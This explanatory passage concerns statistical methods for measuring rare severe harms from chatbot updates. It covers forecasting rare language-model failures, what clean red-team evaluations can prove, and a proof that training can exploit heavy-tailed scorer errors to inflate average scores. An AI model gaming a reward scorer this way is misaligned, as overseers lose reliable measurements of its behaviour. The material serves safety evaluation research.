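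Estimating *ξ* is difficult, as Zhou found when measuring the toxicity of text from four open models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise *ξ* by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The toxicity scores had light tails on a scale with no upper limit, but the original scale, which stops at 1, made the tails look very heavy, with *ξ* around 0.9 to 1.2. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in *ξ* takes at least 1,570 cases above the threshold for each model. The bank would need about four million conversations on the new version to collect that many incidents of any severity.

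### Problems that a different measure leaves in place

All these measures depend on the same few severe incidents, so if a trial contains only four, the estimate will be imprecise whichever outcome is used.

Missing overlap is another problem because, as with averages, each grade must occur on both versions for every type of customer. Suppose the new chatbot passes every conversation about inheritance scams, while the old one failed half of them. There are then no data on what happens when the new version gives bad advice about such a scam. A statistical model will still produce an estimate, based on how failures turn out in other conversations.

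The graded sample may also contain no severe incidents. If the bank grades 1 percent of live conversations, a trial with 7 million conversations in each arm would contain about 28 severe incidents, and the bank would grade 0.28 of them on average. The bank can fix this by grading every conversation that led to an incident and a random sample of the rest, then weighting the sample to represent all conversations.

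That remedy doesn't work for a benchmark. If its 1,000 test requests involve only everyday payments, nobody can tell from the score that the chatbot has become worse at handling elaborate scams. The analysis would attribute the extra severe losses to the direct effect but wouldn't show that staff handovers caused them.

### How many individuals the update harms

A quantile effect describes a change in the population as a whole, which may not match the change any individual experiences. The direct effect of +99 at the 99.9998th percentile compares the customer at that rank on the new version with the customer at that rank on the old one, who may be a different person. If an update saved one customer from ruin and ruined another, every quantile effect would be zero.

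Results from a randomised trial limit how many individuals the intervention could have harmed. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) derive sharp bounds, the narrowest that the data allow without further assumptions. For a yes-or-no outcome, the share harmed is at least the net rise in bad outcomes and at most the share of bad outcomes under the treatment. The bank's update therefore caused severe incidents in 2 to 3 conversations per million. For incidents of any severity, the range is 0 to 403 per million, so the update could have caused every incident that remained, even though it cut the total by 60 percent.

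The bounds can also use the grades, but only if the bank can set an upper limit on how often the update made a grade worse. That limit would have to be as low as a few conversations per million to make a difference here.

A treatment can harm many people even when the surrogate metric looks good for everyone. Ma and colleagues construct a population in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome, and the treatment raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points. The treatment still harms 23.5 percent of people through a direct effect that bypasses the surrogate. Of the existing surrogate criteria they examined, only one rules this out without extra assumptions, and it requires the whole effect to pass through a surrogate with only two possible values.

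After an incident, a victim or a court may want to know whether the update caused it. If the update never prevents a severe incident, the probability that it did is 1 minus the ratio of the old rate to the new one, or 1 − 1/3 = 67 percent. *Mediated probabilities of causation* (Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky, 2024) splits this kind of probability into a part through the mediator and a direct part. The split requires the cross-world assumption and the assumption that the exposure never improves the mediator. The second assumption suits a toxic chemical better than a safety update, whose purpose is to improve the metric.

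### Forecasting failures that tests haven't shown

Few developers can wait for severe incidents to accumulate, so researchers have tried to predict rare failures from smaller tests. OpenAI used replayed conversations to forecast the rates of misbehaviour that occurred in the replays. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates to failures that may not appear in the test.

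A prompt that gets a safe reply on one try might get a harmful one in a thousand tries. The method, developed largely at Anthropic, therefore estimates the probability *p* of a harmful reply to each test prompt. The researchers convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each is among the prompts. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend the line to estimate how likely the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment is to get a harmful reply.

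In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has gone from −6 to −4, so its magnitude has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 has a 0.2 percent chance, and the riskiest in a million has a 6.5 percent chance.

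Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and 34 percent were too low. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, and the prompts in both came from the same source.

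Most of those experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, because estimating the chance of any harmful reply takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate that chance by altering a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sampling from the altered model, and weighting each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

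Their results for Llama 3.1 8B show why such estimates are needed. The model gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when each was tried once, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them when each was tried 10,000 times. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues also used 30 percent of their reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70 percent, and the forecasts were accurate. This test is easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the second set is only about twice as large as the first and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both sets. The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on an AI judge.

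The straight-line forecast has done worse on real users' prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used public chat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They say this can happen because the tail is heavier than the method assumes, so the line curves upwards, or because deployment contains a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test lacks. In the second case, no forecast based only on common prompts can do well if scores on those prompts are a poor guide to scores on the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train models to make the forecast accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 without making the worst cases worse.

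More prompts don't always help either. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that if a developer samples each prompt a fixed number of times, even unlimited prompts leave a range of possible success rates for larger numbers of attempts. Concentrating samples on the inputs most likely to fail can be more efficient. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, where they found that a small subset of inputs caused most failures. They also found that models with indistinguishable benchmark accuracy differed substantially in how often they failed.

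The bank could use such forecasts to compare two versions before release. But the forecasts concern only what a model writes, so they could completely miss the bank's extra severe losses, which came from conversations that no longer reached its staff.

### What a clean red-team result can prove

Developers often report that red-teamers tried to elicit some kind of harm and never succeeded. How much this proves depends on how common the harm would be if the model were unsafe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) starts from the probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ that none of *n* independent attempts elicits the harm when the true harm rate is *p*.

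| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses to them, that is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1 percent but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000.

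To locate the boundary, Kaur compares a risky model that has harm rate *p* with a safer one that has *r* times that rate. For a clean result to multiply the odds that the model is the risky one by *τ* or less, the harm rate must be at least about

*p* = −ln *τ* ÷ (*N* × (1 − *r*))

where *N* is the largest number of attempts the developer can afford. With 100,000 attempts and a safer model that has half the risk, a clean result can halve the odds only if the risky model's rate is above about 14 per million. Below that, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

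The bank's severe incidents are well below the boundary. A clean run of 100,000 conversations would occur 74 percent of the time at 3 severe incidents per million, and 90 percent of the time at 1 per million, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate. Halving the odds of the higher rate would take about 350,000 clean conversations.

Clustering weakens the evidence further. If each template is used to write 25 similar prompts, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

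Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than fixed prompts about whether a model is unsafe. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Getting the same reduction from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85 percent of safe models, five failures would be weaker evidence of safety than that single failure. Developers therefore need to measure how often their red-teamers succeed against models already known to be safe or unsafe, but few report this.

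None of this limits harm in deployment unless the test resembles deployment. If every severe loss comes from a type of scam that the test leaves out, a model could pass the test every time while customers lose their savings. Kaur found that two popular benchmarks differ markedly from ordinary chat traffic, but those benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, of which there is no large public record.

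### When a few replies carry the average score

Average evaluation scores can also mislead. Zhou summarises a 2024 proof by Kwa and colleagues about training a model to maximise an average score, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the error in the score has a heavy tail, this training can push the average arbitrarily high while hardly changing the model.

As an invented example, suppose the scorer overrates a reply by more than *t* points with probability 1/*t*², so errors above a million points occur once in a trillion replies. A new model produces such replies once in a thousand, and the other 99.9 percent of its replies are the same as before. Its average score rises by at least 1,000 points, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far a model has moved, is only 0.02. If the probability of an error instead fell exponentially with its size,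 on a scale of about one point, error could raise the average by only about 0.2 points at the same divergence.

The result shows only that such a model can exist, and ordinary training may never find it. It also requires errors with no upper limit, so it doesn't apply to a pass rate or a score out of 100. According to Zhou, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models (models trained to score replies) and concluded that their errors were light-tailed. A developer that uses an unbounded score can check for the problem by reading the highest-scoring replies or by testing whether the gain remains after capping the score.

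### When the average is enough

An average is usually the better choice for harm that is frequent and bounded. Kaur calculates that at a harm rate of 1 percent, 4,670 prompts in each arm give an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of that rate. If severity can't exceed 1, two extra incidents per million can add at most 2 to a total that has fallen by 600, so the average can't miss a disaster. A bank that refunds every loss above a modest sum comes close to capping the severity of financial harm, though not of distress.

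Measures of the worst cases also miss some harm. An exceedance probability with a threshold of 10 does not change when the bank prevents 600 small losses per million. An average counts every loss, and to use one the bank must state how many small losses it considers as bad as one ruined customer. In Zhou's experiment, looking at the shape of the tail added nothing reliable to the average and the worst-tenth average.

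If 100 is the right severity, the new version does less harm overall than the old one. But the bank could do better still by keeping the new advice and restoring the handovers to staff. If the two parts work separately, as the example assumes, that would leave 400 mild incidents and one severe one, or 500 units of harm per million conversations. The bank can see this option if it reports the effects as −600 and +200 instead of as 150 percent.
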